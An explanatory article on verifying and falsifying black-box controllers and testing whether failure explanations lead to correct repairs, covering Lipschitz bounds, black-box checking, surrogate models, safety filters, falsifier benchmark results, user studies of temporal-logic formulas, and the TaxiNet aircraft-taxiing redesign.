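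Suppose a controller has one input between 0 and 1, L is 10, and every test has a robustness of just over 0.5. Each test then covers slightly more than 0.05 on either side, so ten evenly spaced tests prove that every input passes. Two inputs require a grid of 10 × 10 tests, and d inputs require 10<sup>d</sup>. The transmission benchmark has ten inputs if seven throttle settings and three brake settings describe a run. That makes 10 billion tests, which would take more than 300 years at one simulation per second. If the robustness were half as large, 1,024 times as many tests would be needed.

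L has to come from a source other than the tests, such as a supplier who knows how the controller works, because the steepest change between two tested inputs shows only that L is at least that large. For example, the cart controller with the fault at 9.137 metres would look smooth in 1,000 tests.

L may also be very large. If the difference between two runs grows by 10% per step, it is almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. Some controllers also change their output abruptly. Yang and Ozay (2021), in *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections*, point out that a controller without memory that can pass an obstacle on either side has to switch from left to right somewhere. If it switches instantly, no finite L exists. They also tested a neural network that steers a simulated car around a truck. Its output is continuous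 but changes sharply in the middle of the road, where they found a collision.

### Learning an automaton

Black-box checking, the method of Peled and colleagues, is for systems with a finite number of states. It assumes that the system is deterministic, that the tester can reset it and knows all possible inputs, and that the system has at most n states. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*, describe it as a loop:

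1. A learning program sends input sequences to the system and builds an automaton that reproduces the outputs.
2. A model checker compares the automaton with the requirement.
3. If the automaton violates the requirement, the program tries the same input sequence on the real system. If the violation occurs there too, it is a genuine counterexample. If not, the program uses the run to correct the automaton.
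4. If the automaton meets the requirement, a testing program looks for input sequences on which the automaton and the system differ. The learning program uses any difference to correct the automaton.
5. The loop ends when the program finds a counterexample or the tests in step 4 find no more differences.

The second ending is a proof only if the tests in step 4 would have exposed every possible difference. A method by Vasilevskii and Chow constructs such a set of tests for a known n. According to *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013), its cost grows in proportion to

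l² · n · p<sup>n−l+1</sup>,

where l is the number of states in the automaton and p is the number of possible inputs. If p is 10 and the automaton has 20 states, the last factor is 10 for n = 20 but a million for n = 25. Each additional state that the system might have makes the comparison about ten times as expensive. No cleverer method can avoid exponential growth in the worst case, because any of the extra states could form a combination lock.

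The guarantee does not hold if the system has more than n states. Pellen and colleagues think it is usually unrealistic to assume a known bound on the number of states, and suggest that the main goal should be to find bugs quickly. They evaluated the method on 77 models of real network protocols and embedded controllers. Where the program could learn the full model, checking every intermediate automaton exposed violations with 3% of the queries needed when checking only the final one. On a difficult set of industrial benchmarks, the method found 96% of the violations, even though the program could not always learn the full model.

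Vehicles fit the assumptions less well than protocols do. If a computer stores the mountain car's position and velocity as 32-bit numbers, there are up to 18 billion billion combinations. FalCAuN, a competition tool based on black-box checking, therefore simplifies the inputs. For the transmission, it allows only throttle settings of 0, 50 and 100 and brake settings of 0 and 325, spaced two seconds apart. Even a complete comparison would not cover a run with the throttle at 70. FalCAuN also simplifies the outputs and can miss what happens between recorded moments. Partly for this reason, the competition's validator could not confirm some of FalCAuN's counterexamples.

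### Proofs about a surrogate

An engineer could also train a small neural network as a surrogate for the black box and then verify the surrogate. The proof would apply to the black box only if she also proved a limit on how much the two can differ. If the surrogate car never exceeds 118, and the real car's speed never differs from the surrogate's by more than 1.5, then the real car never exceeds 119.5. An average difference of 0.5 across 10,000 tests would not be enough, because the difference could be much larger for an untested input.

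The engineer needs another assumption to prove that the difference between the surrogate and the real car stays within a bound for every permitted input, because that claim covers behavior she hasn't tested. Random sampling can only show that large differences are rare. If the surrogate stays within 1.5 of the real car in 2,995 new random runs, she can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of runs break the speed limit. She could reach the same conclusion without a surrogate by checking the speed limit directly in those runs.

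Statistical estimates from a surrogate can be badly wrong. Part-X, one of the methods in the competition report, divides the inputs into regions and fits a statistical surrogate to the robustness in each. It then estimates the share of inputs that fail, with upper and lower limits at 95% confidence. One requirement for the transmission is that the car stays in second gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. In the version with a fixed input format, Part-X's upper limit on the share of inputs that violate this requirement was zero, although it had found violations in all ten attempts. Random testing found a violation after 74 simulations on average, so roughly one input in 75 fails.

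Counterexamples found on a surrogate model are easier to transfer to the original system than proofs, because replaying the input on the original shows whether the failure is real. Without the replay, an engineer might try to repair a fault that exists only in the surrogate. ARIsTEO, a tool for models that take hours to simulate, also uses each spurious counterexample to improve its surrogate.

### A known plant with an unknown controller

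Engineers often have good equations for a vehicle's motion even when they cannot read its controller, and these equations alone can prove a few things. Suppose the cart starts 8 to 10 metres from the wall and its motor can move it at most 3 metres per step. The cart cannot reach the wall in two steps, whatever the controller does. It could reach the wall by the third step, so a proof covering three or more steps has to take the controller's outputs into account.

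Yang and Ozay use the plant's equations to search for counterexamples. They assume that the controller has no memory, that they can query it at any measurement, and that they know the limits of the disturbances and sensor errors. Their program works backwards from the violation:

1. It computes states from which the disturbances can force a violation whatever the controller does. These form the first target.
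2. It looks for a measurement at which every action is risky. For each action, there must be a true state that could have produced this measurement and from which the action, with some disturbance, leads into the target.
3. It asks the controller what it does at this measurement.
4. It computes all states that could have produced the measurement and from which the controller's answer can lead into the target. These become the new target.
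5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the target contains a permitted starting state, and then constructs the complete run from there.

The set calculations use only the plant and the sensor, so they do not become harder if the controller is a large neural network. In one test, a vehicle had to pass an obstacle on the left or right. The program found a violation for each of four controllers, including a neural network, in 21 to 24 seconds. Sensor errors made the vehicle appear to be on the other side of the switching line, so each controller kept changing the vehicle's direction until it was too late to avoid the obstacle.

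In another test, two cars approached a junction, and each calculated which of them could cross first. Dozens of random simulations produced no collision, but the program found one. The cars had identical positions and speeds, but sensor errors caused each to calculate that it had priority, so both accelerated and collided.

Yang and Ozay tested S-TaLiRo, an established black-box falsifier, on eight cases. It found a violation in only one, even after hours of searching. They call the comparison unfair because S-TaLiRo doesn't use the plant's equations, which makes its problem harder.

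The program cannot prove that a controller is safe, because it examines only some measurements and can miss a violation. In 11 of 18 randomly generated problems, it found a violation that began from a permitted starting state. In the other seven, the violating run began outside the permitted states. Yang and Ozay see no clear way to verify a system with unknown components except by statistical methods.

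A counterexample can transfer from a simplified plant to a more detailed one. In the example with two cars, the simplified model replaces the part of the air resistance that grows with the square of the speed with an unknown number within fixed limits. The program accepts a step towards the collision only if the step works for every number within these limits. Since the true value of that part is one of those numbers, the collision also occurs in the detailed model.

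### Adding a safety filter

If engineers may add a component to the system, they can prove safety without knowing anything about the controller. They first need the largest set R of safe states such that, from each state in R, some action keeps the system in R whatever the disturbance. Yang and Ozay describe the standard way to compute R. A program starts with all safe states, removes those from which disturbances can force the system out of the set, and repeats this until no more states need to be removed.

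A safety filter sits between the controller and the plant. At each step, it uses the plant model to check whether the controller's action would keep the system in R for every permitted disturbance. If so, the filter lets the action through. Otherwise, it substitutes a backup controller's action, which keeps the system in R. A system that starts in R therefore never leaves it.

For the cart, the filter can use the control envelope that permits any move shorter than the distance to the wall. If the controller orders a 5-metre move when the wall is 4 metres away, the filter might replace it with a 2-metre move. The filter enforces the envelope during operation, whereas Teuber and colleagues prove before use that a network obeys such an envelope.

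The proof covers the controller and filter together. It would hold even for a controller that always steers at the wall, and that controller would crash if someone switched the filter off. The proof also does not show that the system completes its task. If the filter intervenes at nearly every step, the vehicle may stay safe but never arrive, so engineers still need to test how often the filter intervenes.

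The guarantee now depends on the plant model, the limits on disturbances, the filter's software and the sensors. Yang and Ozay give an example with two actions, blue and red, where the safe choice is blue in state 3 and red in state 4. A controller that knows the exact state can stay safe forever from either. But if the sensor can give the same reading in both states, no controller is safe from both starting points. A filter designed for exact measurements could then choose the wrong action, even though its proof is correct.

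### How well do falsifiers find violations?

When none of these assumptions is justified, engineers can still search for counterexamples. In September 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared their language-model falsifier with the best results from the previous year's competition, reported in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025). Each tool had ten attempts to violate each of 21 requirements. The language model could use up to 100 simulations per attempt and the other tools up to 1,500. The strongest competitor was FReaK, which fits a linear surrogate model to recorded runs, computes which input should come closest to a violation, and tries that input on the original system.

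The table gives the number of successful attempts out of ten for five of the requirements, with the average number of simulations per success in parentheses.

| Requirement | Random testing | Language model | FReaK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 10 (1.0) | 10 (4.8) |
| Car stays in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it | 1 (923) | 0 | 10 (8.7) |
| Magnet with a neural controller settles at the desired position | 10 (38.6) | 1 (97) | 10 (2.0) |
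| Last two of five cars regularly keep a gap of at least 8 | 0 | 5 (58.6) | 10 (176.7) |
| Steam condenser with a neural controller keeps its pressure within limits | 0 | 0 | 10 (45.1) |

All 21 requirements can be violated, so every attempt that found no violation missed one. Many of the benchmarks are easy. Random testing found violations of 12 requirements in all ten attempts, but it never found any for six others.

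Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a smaller model to test how much signal names help. When the inputs for the speed limit were numbered instead of named and the prompt left out the requirement, the model needed 25.2 simulations on average and failed in one attempt out of ten. With the names and the requirement, it always succeeded and needed 1.4 simulations on average. The gear requirement is harder because gears change in whole steps. Robustness stays the same for many different inputs, so it doesn't show which way to change them.

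Simulation counts also leave out some of the computing time and manual work. With the larger model, each step on the transmission benchmark took about 82 seconds. In the 2026 competition, ATheNA's developers studied each model to write a scoring function for every requirement, and FlexiFal's developers chose some of its settings by trial and error.

Eight tools took part in that competition, and Khandait and colleagues declared no winner. GLLMPro, an entry that uses a language model, found a violation of the car's speed limit in the first simulation of every attempt, while ARIsTEO and ATheNA never found one. GLLMPro and the falsifier of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues both used GPT-5 models from 2025, so newer models may well do better.

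The permitted form of the inputs also made a large difference. For the first-gear requirement, random testing succeeded in one attempt out of ten when each tool could use its own input format. When all tools had to use inputs that jump between constant values, random testing succeeded in all ten attempts and needed 20.5 simulations on average. GLLMPro also succeeded in all ten attempts with this format. A failed search may therefore have used the wrong kind of input.

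A proof covers every run that the model permits, while a search that finds no violation covers only the inputs that the tool simulated. After 1,500 random runs without a violation, an engineer could claim with 95% confidence that at most 0.2% of runs fail. She cannot claim this if an optimiser chose the inputs, because the runs are then not a random sample.

On the steam condenser, for example, FReaK found a violation in every attempt in 2025, after 45 simulations on average. It did not take part in 2026, and none of the tools that attempted the condenser that year found a violation. An engineer with only the 2026 results might have concluded that the condenser's neural controller was safe.

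## Do explanations lead to the right repair?

Once a search has found a violation, engineers have to decide what to change, and an explanation is meant to help them. Researchers test whether it does in three main ways:

- They plant a fault and see whether the explanation points to it.
- They change what the explanation blames, run the system on fresh cases and see whether the failures stop.
- They give the explanation to people and measure whether they make better decisions with it.

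Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. A repair can also work even if the explanation was wrong. If an engineer blames the camera for a collision, replaces it and lowers the top speed as a precaution, the lower speed alone may prevent the next collision. She should therefore change one thing at a time, including things the explanation does not blame. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies this standard to explanations of language models' behavior. It supports each accepted cause with a change that altered how often the behavior occurred, and each rejected cause with a change that made no difference.

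### Can people read a formula correctly?

Many failure rules are formulas in temporal logic, which researchers often call interpretable. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim. None had tested it on people other than the authors.

Siu and colleagues ran such a test with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Participants saw the start of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and an STL formula that restricted one team's moves. They had to decide whether every plan that obeys the formula wins, answering "yes", "no, some such plans lose" or "no, no plan can obey it". Participants judged 30 cases each and got 45% right on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

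Some formulas appeared in symbols, some in English and some as decision trees. Participants preferred English, but the format made no detectable difference to their accuracy. They usually recognised formulas that guaranteed a win, but when a formula allowed a loss, most of their answers were wrong, which is the more dangerous mistake in a safety check. Participants familiar with formal methods were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

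*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether working through examples helps. Each of the 55 participants saw ten formulas and answered whether the team always wins or can lose, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Some participants only read the formulas. Others had to draw three winning paths before answering "always wins", or one losing path before answering "can lose". Some of those who drew paths also had a monitor that checked whether the paths obeyed the formula.

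| Task | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths with a monitor | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Drawing may have helped so little because three winning paths do not show that every permitted path wins. When a formula allowed a loss, participants who wrongly answered "always wins" had often drawn paths that obeyed the formula.

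Siu told MIT News that the formulas in the 2023 experiment were no longer than a paragraph of text, much shorter than those for any real system. Neither experiment used explanations of failures, and judging every permitted plan is harder than understanding one failed run. But an engineer reading a failure rule has a similar task, because she has to work out which runs it covers.

### Counterexample explanations at Bosch

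*A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations on engineers at Bosch. In a survey of 41 engineers, most favoured using formal methods but found the notation and the results hard to understand. Another 13 people, all with some experience of formal methods, took part in an experiment.

The engineers had to find out why the requirements for a system's components did not guarantee the requirement for the whole system. For such a problem, a model checker's raw output is a long formula and a counterexample. The explanation states in near-English which requirements conflict and which components they belong to, and marks the faulty state in the counterexample. All 13 engineers first used the raw output for a simplified airbag system and then, within 15 days, the explanation for a real power steering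 system.

| Correctly identified | Raw output, airbag | Explanation, steering |
|---|---|---|
| Both conflicting components | 8 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| All conflicting requirements | 4 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Reason for the conflict | 4 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| A suitable fix | 4 of 13 | 9 of 13 |

The last two rows count only engineers who found at least part of the conflicting requirements. The result for fixes is the most informative, because engineers can read the components and requirements in the explanation but must work out the fix themselves.

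The experiment had no control group, so practice with the airbag may have helped the engineers with the steering system. But the explanation was also at a disadvantage, because the steering system was more complex and Kaleeswaran and colleagues had highlighted the conflicting requirement in the raw output. A stronger design would randomly assign engineers to the raw output or the explanation and give everyone the same system.

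All 13 engineers said the explanation helped them understand the problem. Only four of the nine who gave an opinion wanted to use it in their own projects. The others did not, mainly because it did not fit their existing tools and processes.

### Do language models explain results faithfully?

Language models can turn technical results into plain English, but they may add errors. In *Understanding on the Edge* (2026), people rated model-written explanations of software tests at the boundary between two behaviors. One explanation of a date function contained an invented claim, and participants rated its correctness low.

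An explanation can also faithfully report a wrong result. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026) tested language models on 260 incidents for which detectors had already chosen a cause. An automatic check accepted an explanation only if it stated that cause. The detectors chose the wrong cause in 26 incidents, and every accepted explanation of those incidents repeated the error.

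*Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) checks whether an explanation is faithful by translating it back into a certificate. A certificate here is a structured record that supports a verifier's verdict, such as the states on a path to a violation.

1. A small neural network turns the certificate into English.
2. A second network, which receives only the English text, rebuilds the certificate.
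3. A conventional program compares the two certificates. If the rebuilt one contains no false fact, the explanation counts as sound.

On 420 certificates about financial compliance procedures, 90.0% of the small network's explanations were sound, compared with 76.1% for the best pair of language models, which used Claude Opus 4.5 in both roles. However, the network could try up to 37 settings for a certificate, and for many certificates the program kept the text that preserved the most facts. With a single setting, the network reached only 61.7%. The language models had one attempt per certificate. Newer models have since replaced the language models tested.

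The check can miss errors if the second network guesses the right certificate from an unclear text. A sound explanation may also be incomplete. If a certificate lists four states and the text mentions three, the rebuilt certificate can contain no false facts but cover only 75% of the original. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore report coverage separately. Of the 42 unsound explanations, 20 gave a state the wrong role, for example by placing it in the wrong part of a proof.

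The staff responsible for the procedures found the texts understandable, but Rodriguez and colleagues have not yet run a formal study with readers. Their check compares the text only with the certificate, so it cannot detect a wrong model or requirement.

### Planted faults in robot software

*ROBODX* (Dan, 2026) plants faults in working navigation software for a simulated robot and asks language-model agents to repair it. A repair counts as "verified" based on tests rather than formal verification. The robot must pass unit tests, complete 21 simulated missions that the agent never sees, and drive the same path when the whole map is shifted and rotated.

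In one task, the software has two faults. The heading gain, which determines how strongly the robot steers back to its route, is ten times too low, and a speed cap that slows the robot while it turns is missing. The low gain alone makes 6 of the 21 missions fail, the missing cap alone makes none fail, and both together make 16 fail. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 corrected the gain but did not add the missing cap, and its repair passed every check.

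In at least ten of the 16 failed missions, fixing either fault would have prevented the failure, so both faults pass the but-for test. An agent that stops once the robot drives correctly can easily leave one fault unrepaired. If a later change made the robot turn slowly again, the missing cap could contribute to new failures.

Dan calls a fault "quiet" if it causes no mission to fail by itself. The following results are for 50 tasks with two faults, at least one of them quiet:

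| Model | Verified repairs | Verified repairs that removed both faults |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 27 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 43 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 48 | 26 |
| GPT 6.1 | 49 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49 | 17 |

Some faults remained for reasons other than poor diagnosis. Of the 32 faults Opus left, 18 were settings whose correct values were not in the documentation. The instructions also asked for minimal repairs. Without that request, Opus removed both faults in 24 of 50 verified repairs, but the additional successes replaced a wrong setting with another value that differed from the original.

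Dan tested diagnosis separately by hiding the code. The agent received a list of possible causes and could take a limited number of measurements. Opus found the cause in 32 of 44 tasks with one fault, but named both faults in only 10 of 50 tasks with two. A program that chose measurements at random, but had the simulator's results for every possible cause, named both faults in 47 of the 50.

In the task with the missing speed cap, Opus measured the robot's top speed on a long straight. The speed stayed within the limit, so Opus ruled out the missing cap. But another line of code also limits the speed, so the measurement would have been the same with or without the cap.

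Dan then gave four models measurements that, according to the simulator, only the true cause could have produced. The models found the cause in 27 to 38 of 94 tasks. When they also received the simulator's output for every possible cause, they found it in 89 to 94. Predicting that output themselves did not detectably help. A diagnostic agent should therefore have a simulator to test its hypotheses, so that it doesn't have to predict their effects itself. The instructions did not mention that a cause could consist of two faults, which may explain some of the wrong answers.

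With real bugs, researchers usually know only the reported fault, so they cannot count the faults a repair leaves behind. Dan also tested repairs of 97 real bugs in three open-source robot projects. Haiku again scored lowest, and the other three models had similar scores.

### From failures to repair in a taxiing aircraft

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) covers the full cycle from finding failures to repair for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from images taken by a camera on the right wing, and a hand-written controller steers using those estimates. The team searching for failures did not know at first which images Boeing had used to train the network, so it could not target gaps in the training data.

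The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centerline. It had 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the centerline and then had to stay there until the 30-second simulation ended. The program VerifAI varied the starting position and heading, the time of day, the clouds and the rain. In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft failed the requirement 45% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time.

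Plots of the results showed that TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim, and between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres down the runway, where another runway crosses and hides the markings. Surprisingly, it also did badly on clear afternoons, when the images were bright. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and was much fainter under clouds.

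To test this explanation, they simulated a cloudless day with and without shadows, keeping everything else the same. Without shadows, the sharp afternoon swings in performance disappeared. They also repeated the failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft then met the requirement every time, so none of these failures would have happened without the network's errors. A more tolerant steering controller might have prevented some of them despite those errors.

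Fremont and colleagues then trained new networks with the same number of images as the original.

| Training images | Failed the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 9.1% |
| Random mix of all conditions | 18% | 3.9% |
| More evenly spread mix of all conditions | 17% | 0.6% |
| Extra emphasis on the intersection and the start of the runway | 14% | 0.5% |

The new mixes of conditions removed the dependence on time of day and clouds. This repair changed the images for all conditions at once, so it did not use the shadow explanation. The evidence for that explanation therefore comes from the test without shadows. The emphasis on the intersection, however, was based on a diagnosis, and it made the aircraft much less likely to leave the runway there. The aircraft still typically strayed several metres from the centerline.

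Fremont and colleagues state that a failure rate of 14% is far too high for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet is a prototype not meant for use. They do not prove that the system is safe, even for a limited range of conditions, and all their results come from one simulated runway. A proof would have to cover every image the camera could produce under the permitted conditions, which would require a mathematical model of what the camera sees.

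### When a repair moves the failure elsewhere

The network with extra training on the intersection performed worse on the rest of the runway than the other two retrained networks. The training set stayed the same size, so the extra intersection images replaced others. The share of images from the stretches between 400 and 1,200 metres and between 1,600 and 2,000 metres fell from 60% to 15%.

Failures can also increase when engineers add images without removing any. Fremont and colleagues took the network that failed in 18% of runs and continued training it with 20% more images. Adding images of all conditions reduced the failure rate to 15%, but adding images of the intersection alone raised it to 27%.

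A neural network uses the same weights for every image, so training that corrects its estimate in one place can change its estimates elsewhere. A controller stored as a table, like the repaired one for the mountain car, has a similar but smaller problem, because changing a cell affects every run that passes through it.

To find displaced failures, an engineer can test the repaired controller in several steps:

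1. She repeats the original counterexample.
2. She runs new variations of it, since the repair may fit only that one run.
3. She repeats the runs that passed before the repair.
4. She draws fresh random runs from the whole permitted range and compares failure rates under each condition.
5. She searches for new counterexamples, because the old ones exploited weaknesses of the old controller.

A repair can introduce new failures even when it lowers the overall failure rate. Suppose an engineer simulates the same 1,000 starting conditions before and after a repair, and the number of failures falls from 200 to 120. The repair may have fixed 80 runs and broken none, or fixed 130 and broken 50. The engineer can tell these cases apart only by comparing each run with its earlier version.

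Detecting rare new failures requires many fresh random runs. If the repaired controller fails in 0.5% of runs, the engineer needs 598 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

The new tests must also be separate from those that guided the repair. In *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller* (Tripathi, Bafghi and Raissi, 2026), language models wrote robot controllers and corrected them after failed tests. In all five attempts at a two-dimensional navigation task, GPT-5.2 took at most five rounds to produce a controller that passed every test. But the same tests guided the corrections and measured their success, so the result does not show how these controllers perform in new situations.

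Hidden tests can also miss faulty repairs. When Dan deliberately added errors to correct repairs, two of the altered repairs passed the tests despite breaking a stated requirement. The robot kept turning on the spot at its goal, which the tests missed because the check for stopping measured only forward speed.

If the engineer had a proof about the old controller, she usually has to verify the new one. The old certificate may still work, but she has to recheck its conditions, because they depend on the controller's output in each state. If the controller is a table and only a few cells changed, she needs to recheck only the states in those cells. If it is a retrained neural network, she generally has to recheck the whole region, because any output may have changed. A proof based on a safety filter holds for any controller, so it remains valid as long as the filter, the plant and the assumptions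 stay the same.
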